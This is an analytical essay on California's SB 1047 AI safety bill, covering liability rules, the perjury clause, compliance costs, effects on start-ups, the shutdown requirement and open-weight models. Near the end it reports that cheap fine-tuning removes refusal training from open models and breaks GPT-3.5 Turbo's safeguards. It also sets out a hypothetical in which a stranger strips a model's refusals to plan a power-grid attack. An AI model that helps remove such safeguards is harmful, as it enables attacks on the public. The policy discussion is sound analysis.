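The final text of SB 1047 preserved existing rights and remedies but gave victims of an attack no new right to sue. It created duties that negligence law doesn't spell out, such as publishing a protocol and hiring an auditor, and made the Attorney General responsible for enforcing them.

The bill might still have helped victims indirectly, because California courts presume negligence when breaking a safety law causes the kind of injury the law is meant to prevent. The utility would have found it easier to sue a company that had skipped a required step, and it could have read the company's published protocol to look for skipped steps.

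Wiener (2024) called the liability created by SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". He was writing on 1 July to Andreessen Horowitz and to Y Combinator, a firm that funds very young start-ups, to complain that they were misleading founders about the bill. He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. Under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue, and only over models that cost more than $100 million to train.

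Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later that the bill did create new civil liability. The firm argued that most people use software under a contract with its developer, and that courts tend to hold them to the contract when they have lost only money. It said the bill would add expensive duties when there was no agreed way to measure AI safety. The bill would also let the state seek fines of up to 30 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and orders to shut down or delete the model.

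Contracts limit what a disappointed customer can recover, but the utility has no contract with the developer and is suing over wrecked transformers. Wiener was closer to the truth about the kind of disaster the bill addressed. He was also right that existing law covers more models, more plaintiffs and much smaller harms than the bill did. But nobody can use negligence law to fine a company for a bad safety plan that has hurt no one.

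Wiener wrote to the two firms that the Attorney General could sue only "if a catastrophe then occurs", but this was not true of the bill at the time. According to a June analysis by the California State Assembly, orders and damages depended on harm or an imminent threat, but fines did not. Three weeks after Wiener's letter, Anthropic also complained that the state could seek large penalties when no harm had occurred. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right in July 2024 that the bill would create a new kind of civil liability.

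According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), tech companies, investors and researchers also argued that the bill wrongly held developers liable for failing to anticipate harm by users. Negligence law can already hold people liable for failing to anticipate harm by others, as it did in the radio station case. The objection therefore applies equally to negligence law, which is much older than the bill and which a veto would not change.

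### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

Until August, the bill required the company's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The final text required the company to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

Reasonable assurance depends on how confident the company can be in the result, while reasonable care depends on how it behaves. A developer might run every test anyone has thought of and find nothing alarming, while its engineers admit that the tests could easily miss a dangerous skill. It would probably have taken reasonable care, but it is less clear that it would have reasonable assurance. In a field where nobody has good tests, a careful company could fail the older standard of reasonable assurance through no fault of its own.

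Opponents often described that standard as stricter than it was. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), they said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. But the draft stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical certainty. Brookings thought the misreading probably helped get "reasonable assurance" replaced with "reasonable care." It expected the change to make safety work somewhat less rigorous and the law more predictable, since judges have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

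The newsletter essay *SB 1047* explains that courts would compare a developer with an ordinary organisation facing a risk of at least $500 million in harm, and would not expect the developer to promise that its model was safe.

A company can be liable for carelessness even if every other company in its industry is equally careless. American courts have held this since at least 1932, when an appeals court ruled on barges lost in a storm four years earlier. Their tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because an entire trade can be too slow to adopt new equipment. SB 1047 similarly treated industry practice as one relevant factor among several.

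The final text also kept one rule about results, which barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, no matter how much care it had taken. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains "unreasonable risk" as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives engineers little guidance.

### Could a developer have gone to prison?

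Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false".

In the draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April, a developer could avoid many of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out its model having a hazardous capability. By July the exemption had been removed, but officers of every covered developer had to describe, also under penalty of perjury, which critical harms the model might reasonably cause and how likely its safety protocol was to fail.

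Y Combinator's claim was wrong, because perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state that something is true while knowing that it is false. If a company's chief technology officer signs a statement that its model gives no useful help with attacks on power grids, and she believes this because the company's tests were weak, she has made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, but has not committed perjury. A prosecutor would have a case if she had signed it after watching her staff get the model to plan such an attack.

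Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but made the better argument that the officers would be swearing to judgements about vague future risks and could be charged with a crime if they left something out. Their lawyers would tell them to list every risk imaginable, and the list would be useless to readers. The firm cited research on company accounts, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure made analysts' decisions worse.

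Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, leaving ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government. Brookings doubted that this would matter much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often. Some people had worried, though, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. The problem of overlong lists remained, because officers still had to sign an annual assessment of the same risks and their lawyers had good reason to make it long.

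### One attack under four sets of rules

Under existing tort law, nobody can sue over the weak protocol before the attack, and no law requires the company to have a protocol at all. Afterwards, the utility and the other owners of damaged property can sue for up to $520 million, but they have to persuade a jury that a reasonably careful company would have run the missing tests. They can also get punitive damages if they prove malice, oppression or fraud, which requires more than carelessness.

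Under the bill as it stood before August 2024, the company must send its protocol to the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that Wiener later dropped. If an official there notices in 2026 that the tests don't cover an obvious trick, the division can advise the Attorney General, who can sue at once on the ground that the protocol doesn't provide reasonable assurance. In the June draft, the maximum fine for a first violation is 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, which here is at least $15 million. But the Attorney General can't yet get an order to stop or delete the model, because such orders require actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They become available after the attack, along with damages for the victims.

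Under **Anthropic's July proposal**, the company must write, publish and follow a protocol, but it alone decides what goes in. The state can act early only if the company has no protocol, ignores the one it has or lies about it, or if a catastrophe is imminent. The company in this example was careless but honest, so the official who spots the gap can do nothing. After the attack, the weak protocol counts against the company. Anthropic wanted a developer to share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if somebody else launched the attack. In its letter, Anthropic described this as mostly a way of strengthening and clarifying existing tort law, and didn't specify which plaintiffs would bring the case.

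Under the bill's final text, the Attorney General could collect a fine only if the violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. After the attack, the fine for a first violation would be at most $15 million, and the Attorney General could also sue for damages. The text doesn't specify whose losses these would cover, so a court might have awarded damages for the $80 million in lost sales that negligence law leaves out. The utility could still bring its own case.

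| | Who can sue | Before the attack | After the attack | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tort law | Owners of damaged property | Nothing | Compensation of up to $520 million | Ordinary care |
| Bill before August | Attorney General; owners under tort law | Fine of at least $15 million at the maximum rate | The fine, damages, and orders to shut down or delete the model | Reasonable assurance |
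| Anthropic's proposal | The state beforehand; not specified afterwards | Nothing, unless the company broke or lied about its own protocol, or catastrophe was imminent | A share of liability for the damage | Reasonable care, judged partly by the protocol |
| Final text | Attorney General; owners under tort law | An injunction | Fine of up to $15 million, damages, injunction | Reasonable care |

The final text lists injunctions (last row) separately from fines and does not make them depend on harm. The *Section-By-Section Summary* describes them in the same way. On this reading, the Attorney General could have gone to court in 2026 and asked a judge to make the company run the missing tests. Brookings wrote that after the amendments the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, and that this made the bill much less protective. This is roughly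 right for fines, but not for injunctions if the reading above is correct.

The June draft had done the opposite, allowing fines before any harm occurred but not injunctions. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, wrote that the Attorney General had lost the power to sue for negligence before a catastrophe. For a company worth billions, though, a judge's order to fix its testing might have mattered more than a $15 million fine.

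The bill also did not define "damage", although a critical harm of this kind required at least $500 million of it. If the attack had destroyed $80 million worth of equipment and cost businesses $520 million in sales, a court would first have had to decide whether the lost sales counted as damage.

### Should the state wait for a catastrophe?

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state acts against companies for inadequate precautions before these have led to any harm. It thought this might suit a mature industry with settled methods, but that the best methods in AI safety still had to be found through original research. Its own safety policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months writing it, but it was still ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch.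 Anthropic called such policies "wet clay", and argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things, and that companies would then spend their time meeting those requirements.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead, arguing that a company that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent one and knows its own models better than any official does. It added that this approach should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

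This was a clever attempt to get around the disagreement about risk. Under a pure liability rule, Ng and Bengio don't have to agree on the chance of a catastrophe. If Ng is right, there are no catastrophes and the rule costs almost nothing. It could cost more if Ball is right to worry about confused lawsuits, but a sceptic could still reasonably prefer it to a rule that made every company prepare for the catastrophe Bengio thinks possible.

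Companies run by sceptics would take the fewest precautions. Suppose the real chance of the attack on the grid is 1 per cent, but the company's managers believe it is 0.01 per cent. The missing tests cost $2 million and would halve the chance, which makes them worth $3 million. The managers think they are worth only $30,000, so they don't run them. The threat of a lawsuit can't correct their estimate before an attack happens, and everyone connected to the grid shares the risk.

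Anthropic's point about immature science is convincing when it is unclear which of several plausible tests a company should run. It is weaker for the company in this example, because an official could see without doing original research that its protocol left out a test all its rivals used.

A bigger problem is that a company can lose only what it has. A company worth $2 billion could pay for the $600 million attack in full, so the threat of paying should make it careful. But suppose that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and that a precaution would lower the chance of it from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth $500 million to society. It is worth only $10 million to the company's owners, who can lose no more than $2 billion, so they will skip it if it costs $50 million.

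Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem is less severe for a large company like Google than for a young one, and the bill partly addressed it by letting courts reach the assets of affiliated companies that had arranged their structure to avoid liability. But the problem gets worse as the catastrophe gets larger, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Of the disasters the bill covered, liability therefore works worst for the largest, which frightened the bill's supporters most. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a similar warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that a government which waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late.

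Enforcing the law before harm occurs also has limits. The fines in the June draft depended on what a model had cost to build, and a $15 million fine is small for a company that hopes to earn billions from the model. But the company would have to pay while it still existed, and nobody would have to prove who caused a blackout.

### Weil's case that the bill asked too little

Most of the pressure on Wiener came from people who wanted a weaker bill, but in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil called for a stronger one. He and Anthropic both took catastrophe seriously, doubted that legislators knew which precautions would work, and wanted developers to bear more of the risk. They disagreed about how to regulate. Anthropic concluded that the state should not judge protocols in advance, while Weil wanted to keep the bill's requirements,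 which he thought reasonable, and add much heavier liability.

Weil was writing in May about an early draft, which made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. He thought this would lead them to focus on completing the list instead of making their models safe. A company could take every listed precaution and still cause a disaster, because nobody yet knew how to build a reliable frontier model. The Attorney General would also find it extremely hard to prove that a company's precautions had been inadequate if nobody had thought of better ones at the time. The draft also excused developers that had reasonably but wrongly concluded that their models were harmless, but the legislature removed that exemption in June.

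Weil wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thought that training a frontier model met both conditions. Under this rule, the utility would not have had to argue about the missing tests, but it would still have had to show that the harm arose from the model's inherent dangers.

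Weil answered the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they do. If a model does more good than harm, he argued, building it should still be profitable. But that holds only if the developer is also paid for the good the model does. When a model helps a laboratory find a new drug, patients and the drug company receive most of the benefit. A developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may abandon a model that would have done more good than harm.

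Weil knew that strict liability alone would not deter a company that could not pay for the harm it caused, so he suggested punitive damages for near misses. Suppose that one in 500 incidents of a certain type turns into a $100 billion catastrophe, and the company can pay only $2 billion, leaving $98 billion uncovered. If a court adds $196 million in punitive damages to each incident, the company faces the full expected cost while it can still pay. Weil wanted the bill to instruct courts to calculate punitive damages this way. He also wanted its fines to depend on risk, because the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The US Constitution might have prevented such large awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the actual loss, so an incident that did $1 million of damage could hardly justify $196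 million.

Weil wanted developers of dangerous models to buy insurance, with the required cover rising with the model's capabilities. A reckless company would then have to convince a cautious insurer before releasing such a model. Weil accepted that no insurer would cover an unlimited loss, but the insurer would also have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could do. If every insurer refused to offer cover, the requirement would keep the most capable models off the market, and Wiener had promised founders that his bill would not ban models above a certain size.

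## What would the bill have cost start-ups and the industry?

In June 2024, Y Combinator organised a letter against SB 1047 that more than 140 AI companies signed. About half of the start-ups it supports worked on AI, according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), and its head of public policy said the letter took less than 48 hours to put together. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories objected to the burden on developers and said the bill's terms were so vague that judges could interpret them however they liked. They also expected developers to leave the state.

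Opponents who called the bill too expensive could have meant that complying with it would cost a lot, that it would soon apply to start-ups, that companies would leave California, or that investors would invest less. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

### Tests, paperwork and audits

Opponents rarely estimated the cost of compliance. In August 2024, the venture capital trade association NVCA (2024), the start-up advocacy non-profit Engine (2024), Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all sent letters warning of harm to small companies, but none of them estimated how much a developer would have to spend.

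The most detailed estimate of a similar burden concerns a draft European law. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from The Future Society, a think tank that later supported SB 1047, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models. The rules would have required risk evaluations, outside experts, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate was about €1.4 million: €644,000 for five extra people, assumed to work for a little over five months on San Francisco salaries, €410,000 for external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

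The Future Society calculated that €1.4 million was 0.07 per cent of the €2 billion invested in the model, a total that included buying the chips and other hardware. The San Francisco company in the earlier examples spent $150 million on computing at cloud prices, and €1.4 million would be about 1 per cent of that. The think tank, which wanted stricter rules, described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope. It assumed that companies already had teams testing their models for dangers. It also left out the cost of better cybersecurity, which SB 1047 required and which might have been the largest expense for a company with weak security.

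The US Commerce Department has estimated the burden of a much narrower duty. In 2024 it proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, divided the hours by 15 and got 333 hours per company. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Three industry groups told the department that its total was far too low. Such official estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

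In June 2025, New York's legislature was considering the RAISE Act, which at that stage resembled SB 1047 and included regular outside audits. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates, published in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $300 an hour, the first year would cost between $321,000 and $843,000. The chatbots had no records of hours actually worked, and Rinehart took the spread of their answers as a sign of how uncertain the costs were.

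None of these is a sound estimate for SB 1047, but they all suggest a burden of a few million dollars at most, for companies that would each have spent over $100 million on computing for one model. A cost of $15 million, about ten times the Future Society's figure, would still be less than 1 per cent of a €2 billion investment, but it would be a tenth of the San Francisco company's computing budget, which is a serious expense. Fixed costs are hardest on the smallest companies that have to pay them, so there is some merit in the complaint, reported by Fortune, that the bill could favour a few rich companies.

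### How much of the work was new?

A legal duty adds little cost if a company already does what the law requires. In May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the safety testing AI companies were already doing "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047". The California State Assembly's privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous" for the same reason, although it said only that developers "already claim to implement" these procedures.

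Anthropic (2024), which would have had to comply with the bill, told Newsom on 21 August that the amended version "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It was much less worried than before that the bill would hinder innovation, and expected it to affect large developers and mostly exempt smaller ones. It still disliked the short deadline for reporting incidents, the identity checks on cloud customers and the breadth of the whistleblower rules, but thought restrained administration of the law could keep these burdens manageable.

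Anthropic already had a safety policy and staff to carry it out, so its extra costs would have been lower than those of a rival starting from nothing. It told Newsom that some companies still had no such policy. It also had a commercial reason to accept rules that its competitors would find harder to follow. Still, it had severely criticised the previous version of the bill a month earlier, and it would have had to pay to comply too.

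Since then, more of the work has become routine. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies revise their safety frameworks, counts twelve developers that have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. California's SB 53, the narrower law signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework. It also requires developers to disclose information about their models. Those that already do so in the technical reports they release with a model count as complying, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained. For these companies, the disclosure requirement adds almost no cost.

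SB 1047's yearly independent audits would have been a new expense for most companies, and the profession needed to carry them out barely existed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names only Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as having made notable commitments to have outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks.

The newer laws should eventually yield real cost figures. New York signed a revised RAISE Act in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. Developers will pay fees to fund the office that enforces it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The state has since brought the law closer to California's, which may make it easier to comply with both, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Engine and NVCA had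 both feared the cost of complying with inconsistent state rules.

### Would start-ups have had to comply?

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz both overstated their case about start-ups. Wiener told start-ups that the bill did not apply to them, and Andreessen Horowitz replied that it would, because training costs were rising so quickly.

Start-ups had a good argument against the May 2024 draft. According to Wiener's open letter, it covered models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities". As methods improved, a small company might have matched those capabilities for a few million dollars and been regulated like Google. Wiener then added the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. By the time Andreessen Horowitz wrote about the bill in August, it covered a newly trained model only if the model met both the computing and cost thresholds.

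The firm pointed out that the computing used to train leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who had used 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 1.63 years). Training models of that size might by then also have cost more than $100 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. The table counts one euro as one dollar and shows the cost of ten times as much computing, first at unchanged prices and then if a dollar bought 40 per cent more computing each year, an invented rate.

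| Cost of 10^25 operations today | Cost of 10^26 at today's prices | Cost of 10^26 after 20 months of falling prices | Covered if prices fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | $58 million | No |
| $20 million | $200 million | $115 million | Yes |
| $30 million | $300 million | $173 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $500 million | $289 million | Yes |

A company that kept up with the 4.1-fold growth would probably have passed both thresholds within two years, but it would have had to spend several times as much on each new model. A start-up that instead spent $30 million on every model could buy 10^26 operations after about seven years of falling prices, but the bill still wouldn't apply because each model would cost less than $100 million.

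The bill had a price test as well as a computing-power test, so cheaper computing would take models out of the law. Andreessen Horowitz overlooked this when it appealed to Moore's law, the observation that chips keep getting better for the same money. It compared the bill to 1990s export controls that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. A rule based only on computing power does go out of date in this way.

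The firm also said that early-stage start-ups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, on the evidence that many had raised more than that from investors. But start-ups also spend that money on staff, failed experiments and serving customers. If a start-up raises $200 million and spends $80 million on computing over two years, including $25 million on its largest model, it is well below the threshold, which applied to each model separately. NVCA's own figures suggest that few companies could have crossed it. More than 850 Californian AI start-ups had raised $31 billion in 2024 by early August, an average of about $36 million each. A few very large deals push up such averages, so the typical start-up had raised less.

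Those giant deals also show why Wiener was wrong to say that the bill covered no start-ups. It had no exemption for young companies, and some of them raise billions. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, which trains large models without earning revenue. A test based on computing costs would cover it, while most of SB 53 applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's original law also used computing costs, covering developers that had spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers replaced that test with the $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The revenue test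 exempts a well-funded start-up with no sales, however large its models are.

Andreessen Horowitz also made an argument about start-ups that adapt other companies' models. In early August, the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. The firm wrote that at least three existing models exceeded this threshold and that the number would probably triple within a year. But it was counting the computing used to train those models from scratch, while the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The Assembly committee had put the most advanced models of the day at roughly 10^25 operations.

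At $30 million for 10^25 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $90 million. The August amendments also set a minimum of $10 million, which would have mattered once computing became much cheaper. The firm was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. A start-up that fine-tuned below the threshold would have made a derivative, and the safety duties would have stayed with the original developer. Such start-ups could still have suffered if fewer companies had offered them open models to build on.

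Engine accepted that the bill would at first apply to only a handful of developers, but argued that regulators might lower the thresholds once smaller models could do more, much as the federal income tax came to apply to more and more people. Officials could have lowered the operations threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold. If 10^25 operations cost $30 million, then $100 million buys 3.3 × 10^25, so officials could have added models that cost between $100 million and $300 million, but never one that cost $20 million.

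The cost threshold also meant that a company planning a $105 million model could avoid every duty by cutting its budget by 5 per cent or waiting for prices to fall. Under the price trend assumed in the table, a model that costs $110 million to train in January would cost $93 million in July, so if two companies trained identical models six months apart, only the first would have to comply. Engine predicted that companies would stay out of model development to avoid the burden, leaving start-ups with fewer models to choose from. Companies near the threshold seem more likely to trim or delay their projects.

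### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator claimed that companies outside California would escape the bill, creating "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener (2024) answered in July that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, as California's privacy law does. A company that moved to Austin but kept selling its model to Californians would still have been covered.

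But the late text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a developer as a person who trains a covered model, and never mentions doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this omission and argued that a developer could avoid the bill by leaving the state, because courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders.

That conclusion goes too far, because selling a model to people in Los Angeles is conduct in California, even if the company trained it in Texas. A court could therefore have applied the rules on testing and releasing models without extending California law beyond the state. It might have hesitated to enforce the duties that began before training, such as cybersecurity at a data centre in Texas. The legislature could have removed most of the doubt by adding one sentence about developers that offer models in California.

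A company would have had to give up its Californian customers to be sure of escaping the bill. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year in the United States, spread evenly by population. California has about 12 per cent of the country's people, so leaving the state's market would cost the company about $120 million a year. No company would give that up to save a few million dollars on audits and paperwork, but one might if it feared ruinous lawsuits.

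Andreessen Horowitz replied that companies do sometimes abandon a market, and that Apple and Meta had just announced they would withhold AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This is a better argument than the one about headquarters, though neither company had moved. Apple was also worried about Europe's competition law for large technology platforms, which has little in common with SB 1047. If companies did the same in California, San Francisco residents would lose access to models made in their own city, and the companies would lose their nearest customers.

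As evidence of relocation, the firm cited Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple, which was building a campus in North Carolina. Wiener pointed to earlier predictions that Californian regulation would drive the technology industry away, and to San Francisco's recovery after people had declared Miami and Austin its successors. Companies move for many reasons, including wages, taxes and housing, so neither set of examples can isolate the effect of one safety law. NVCA worried that even a slight migration would hurt the state budget, which relies heavily on capital gains taxes, but it did not estimate how many companies would leave.

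### Would investors have held back?

Investors may put less money into a company if they can't tell what a law will require of it. Suppose an investor values a start-up at $500 million and sees a 10 per cent chance that it will one day train a covered model. If it does, compliance will cost $10 million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a court will order it to withdraw the model, at a cost of $2 billion. Training a covered model would then add an expected $30 million in costs, and a 10 per cent chance of that is $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the company's value. If the investor instead puts the chance of a withdrawal order at 20 per cent, the bill's expected cost rises to $41 million, or about 8 per cent of the company's value.

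In this example, almost all the difference comes from how the investor expects judges and officials to behave, and very little from the cost of compliance. Opponents therefore had reason to complain about vague words such as "reasonable". Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts would eventually clarify the law, but that the uncertainty would be harmful in the first few years, when AI development mattered most. Wiener thought the bill would reduce uncertainty, because developers already faced lawsuits under an even less specific negligence standard.

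Some of the alarm was avoidable. In a letter on 6 August, NVCA objected to a rule requiring developers to exclude the possibility of a "hazardous capability". The legislature had removed that rule in June, so investors who relied on the letter would have worried about it needlessly. The amendments later in August, which dropped the perjury clause and narrowed the fines, should have reassured investors further.

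NVCA's $31 billion figure shows that investors were still backing Californian AI companies six months after Wiener introduced the bill. But they may have expected it to fail, or been too excited about AI to care. A better test would compare companies just above and just below the threshold of a law in force, though there would be very few to compare.

### Which costs depend on the danger?

Ng and Bengio could settle much of this dispute without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. They could check the bill's definitions to see which start-ups it covered. A court could decide whether the law applied to a developer in Texas. Companies subject to SB 53 could publish the hours they spend on it, and auditors could quote a price for the audits that SB 1047 would have added. The effect on investment is harder to measure, but that difficulty also has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

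The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm is an exception, because its cost would depend on how common such models were. If no model ever posed such a risk, the ban would cost nothing unless an overcautious company or a mistaken judge applied it to a harmless one. If dangerous models were common, the ban could stop the San Francisco company from earning back the $150 million it spent on training. Someone who shared Bengio's fears would think that loss justified.

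Anthropic's judgment also depended partly on the danger, since it called the burden feasible "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse". A company that expected no catastrophe could agree that the burden was manageable and still think the money wasted.

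## Would the bill have stopped companies from releasing model weights?

Start-ups that can't afford to train a large AI model can download one instead. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, a family of models that anyone could run and alter on their own machines. Such models have "open weights", which means that the developer has published their trained parameters. People often call them open source, although many come with legal limits on their use. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. That is less than half of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have covered it, but opponents worried that the bill would restrict its successors.

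Open weights are difficult for any safety law to deal with. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor customers' requests, close suspicious accounts, fix a flaw for everyone at once or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies. In a Fortune op-ed supporting the bill, Bengio (2024) gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the developer could not take the model back.

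Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune away its training to refuse dangerous requests. According to Brookings, this took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes for the leading open models of 2024. Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, agreed in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that there was no known defence. Testing a model as its developer ships it therefore reveals little about how an altered copy will behave.

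Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that closed models have the same weakness if the company lets customers fine-tune them. In one experiment, researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the examples customers send and close their accounts, while Meta has no such control over someone who has already downloaded Llama.

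### The "kill switch"

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which opponents called a kill switch. According to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's newsletter, Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt students and researchers who study open-weight models, and that restricting open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. If the law had required Meta to shut down every copy of a model, Meta could have complied only by never releasing the model's weights.

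By June, the bill limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and unmodified copies counted as derivatives. But the same definition listed "a covered model" without that limit, which Brookings thought could have caused real confusion. On 11 August, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Zoe Lofgren that the bill was "clear" that developers need not be able to shut down models they had open-sourced. The final amendments removed the ambiguity later that month by applying the same limit to covered models.

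In her letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren also objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, compared the shutdown rule to one requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid, which don't deter anyone from making electrical products. A better answer is that a start-up running its own copy of Llama didn't face this risk, because Meta couldn't shut that copy down. A start-up that rents access to a closed model already depends on a company that can withdraw it. On this point, the final bill was more lenient towards open models than closed ones. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his *Guide to SB 1047* that open models had received a "special exemption", even though the impossibility of shutting them down was part of what made them dangerous.

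### Who answers for an altered copy?

The harder question was how long a developer should remain responsible for a model that other people keep changing. Brookings noted that under the draft of 16 May, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. An amendment then moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train it, as Mowshowitz described in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. By July the threshold was a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

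For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two rules are nearly the same, since the percentage rule sets the threshold at a quarter of that, or 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27, the percentage rule would have kept the original developer responsible until somebody had used more than eight times as much computing as the fixed rule required.

In August Wiener added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which the bill's supporters presented as a protection for open models. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that anyone who spent less on fine-tuning a model would have no obligations as a developer, and that no agency could lower the figure. Fine-tuners had to spend the full $10 million themselves, so a small company would not become responsible for a model it downloaded just because others had spent heavily on it.

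People soon spoke of a "$10 million line" for fine-tuning, but at first the computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have mattered more. At the July 2024 price given by Understanding AI, roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, reaching that threshold would have cost about $30 million. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for a model that someone else had spent $20 million fine-tuning.

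Below the threshold, the releasing company had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July, according to Foley & Lardner, the definition of derivatives included every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendment added the $10 million minimum to that definition too. Read literally, the amended definition oddly excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1 million. A company's lawyers would certainly have raised this gap in court, but they would probably have lost, because the duties also covered the original model, and a court could have found that releasing the original had materially enabled the harm.

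### A stranger with $1 million

Suppose the San Francisco company publishes the weights of its $150 million model in September 2026. A stranger downloads them and spends $1 million training the copy to stop refusing harmful requests and to write better attack code. The stranger then uses the copy to destroy $600 million worth of power grid equipment.

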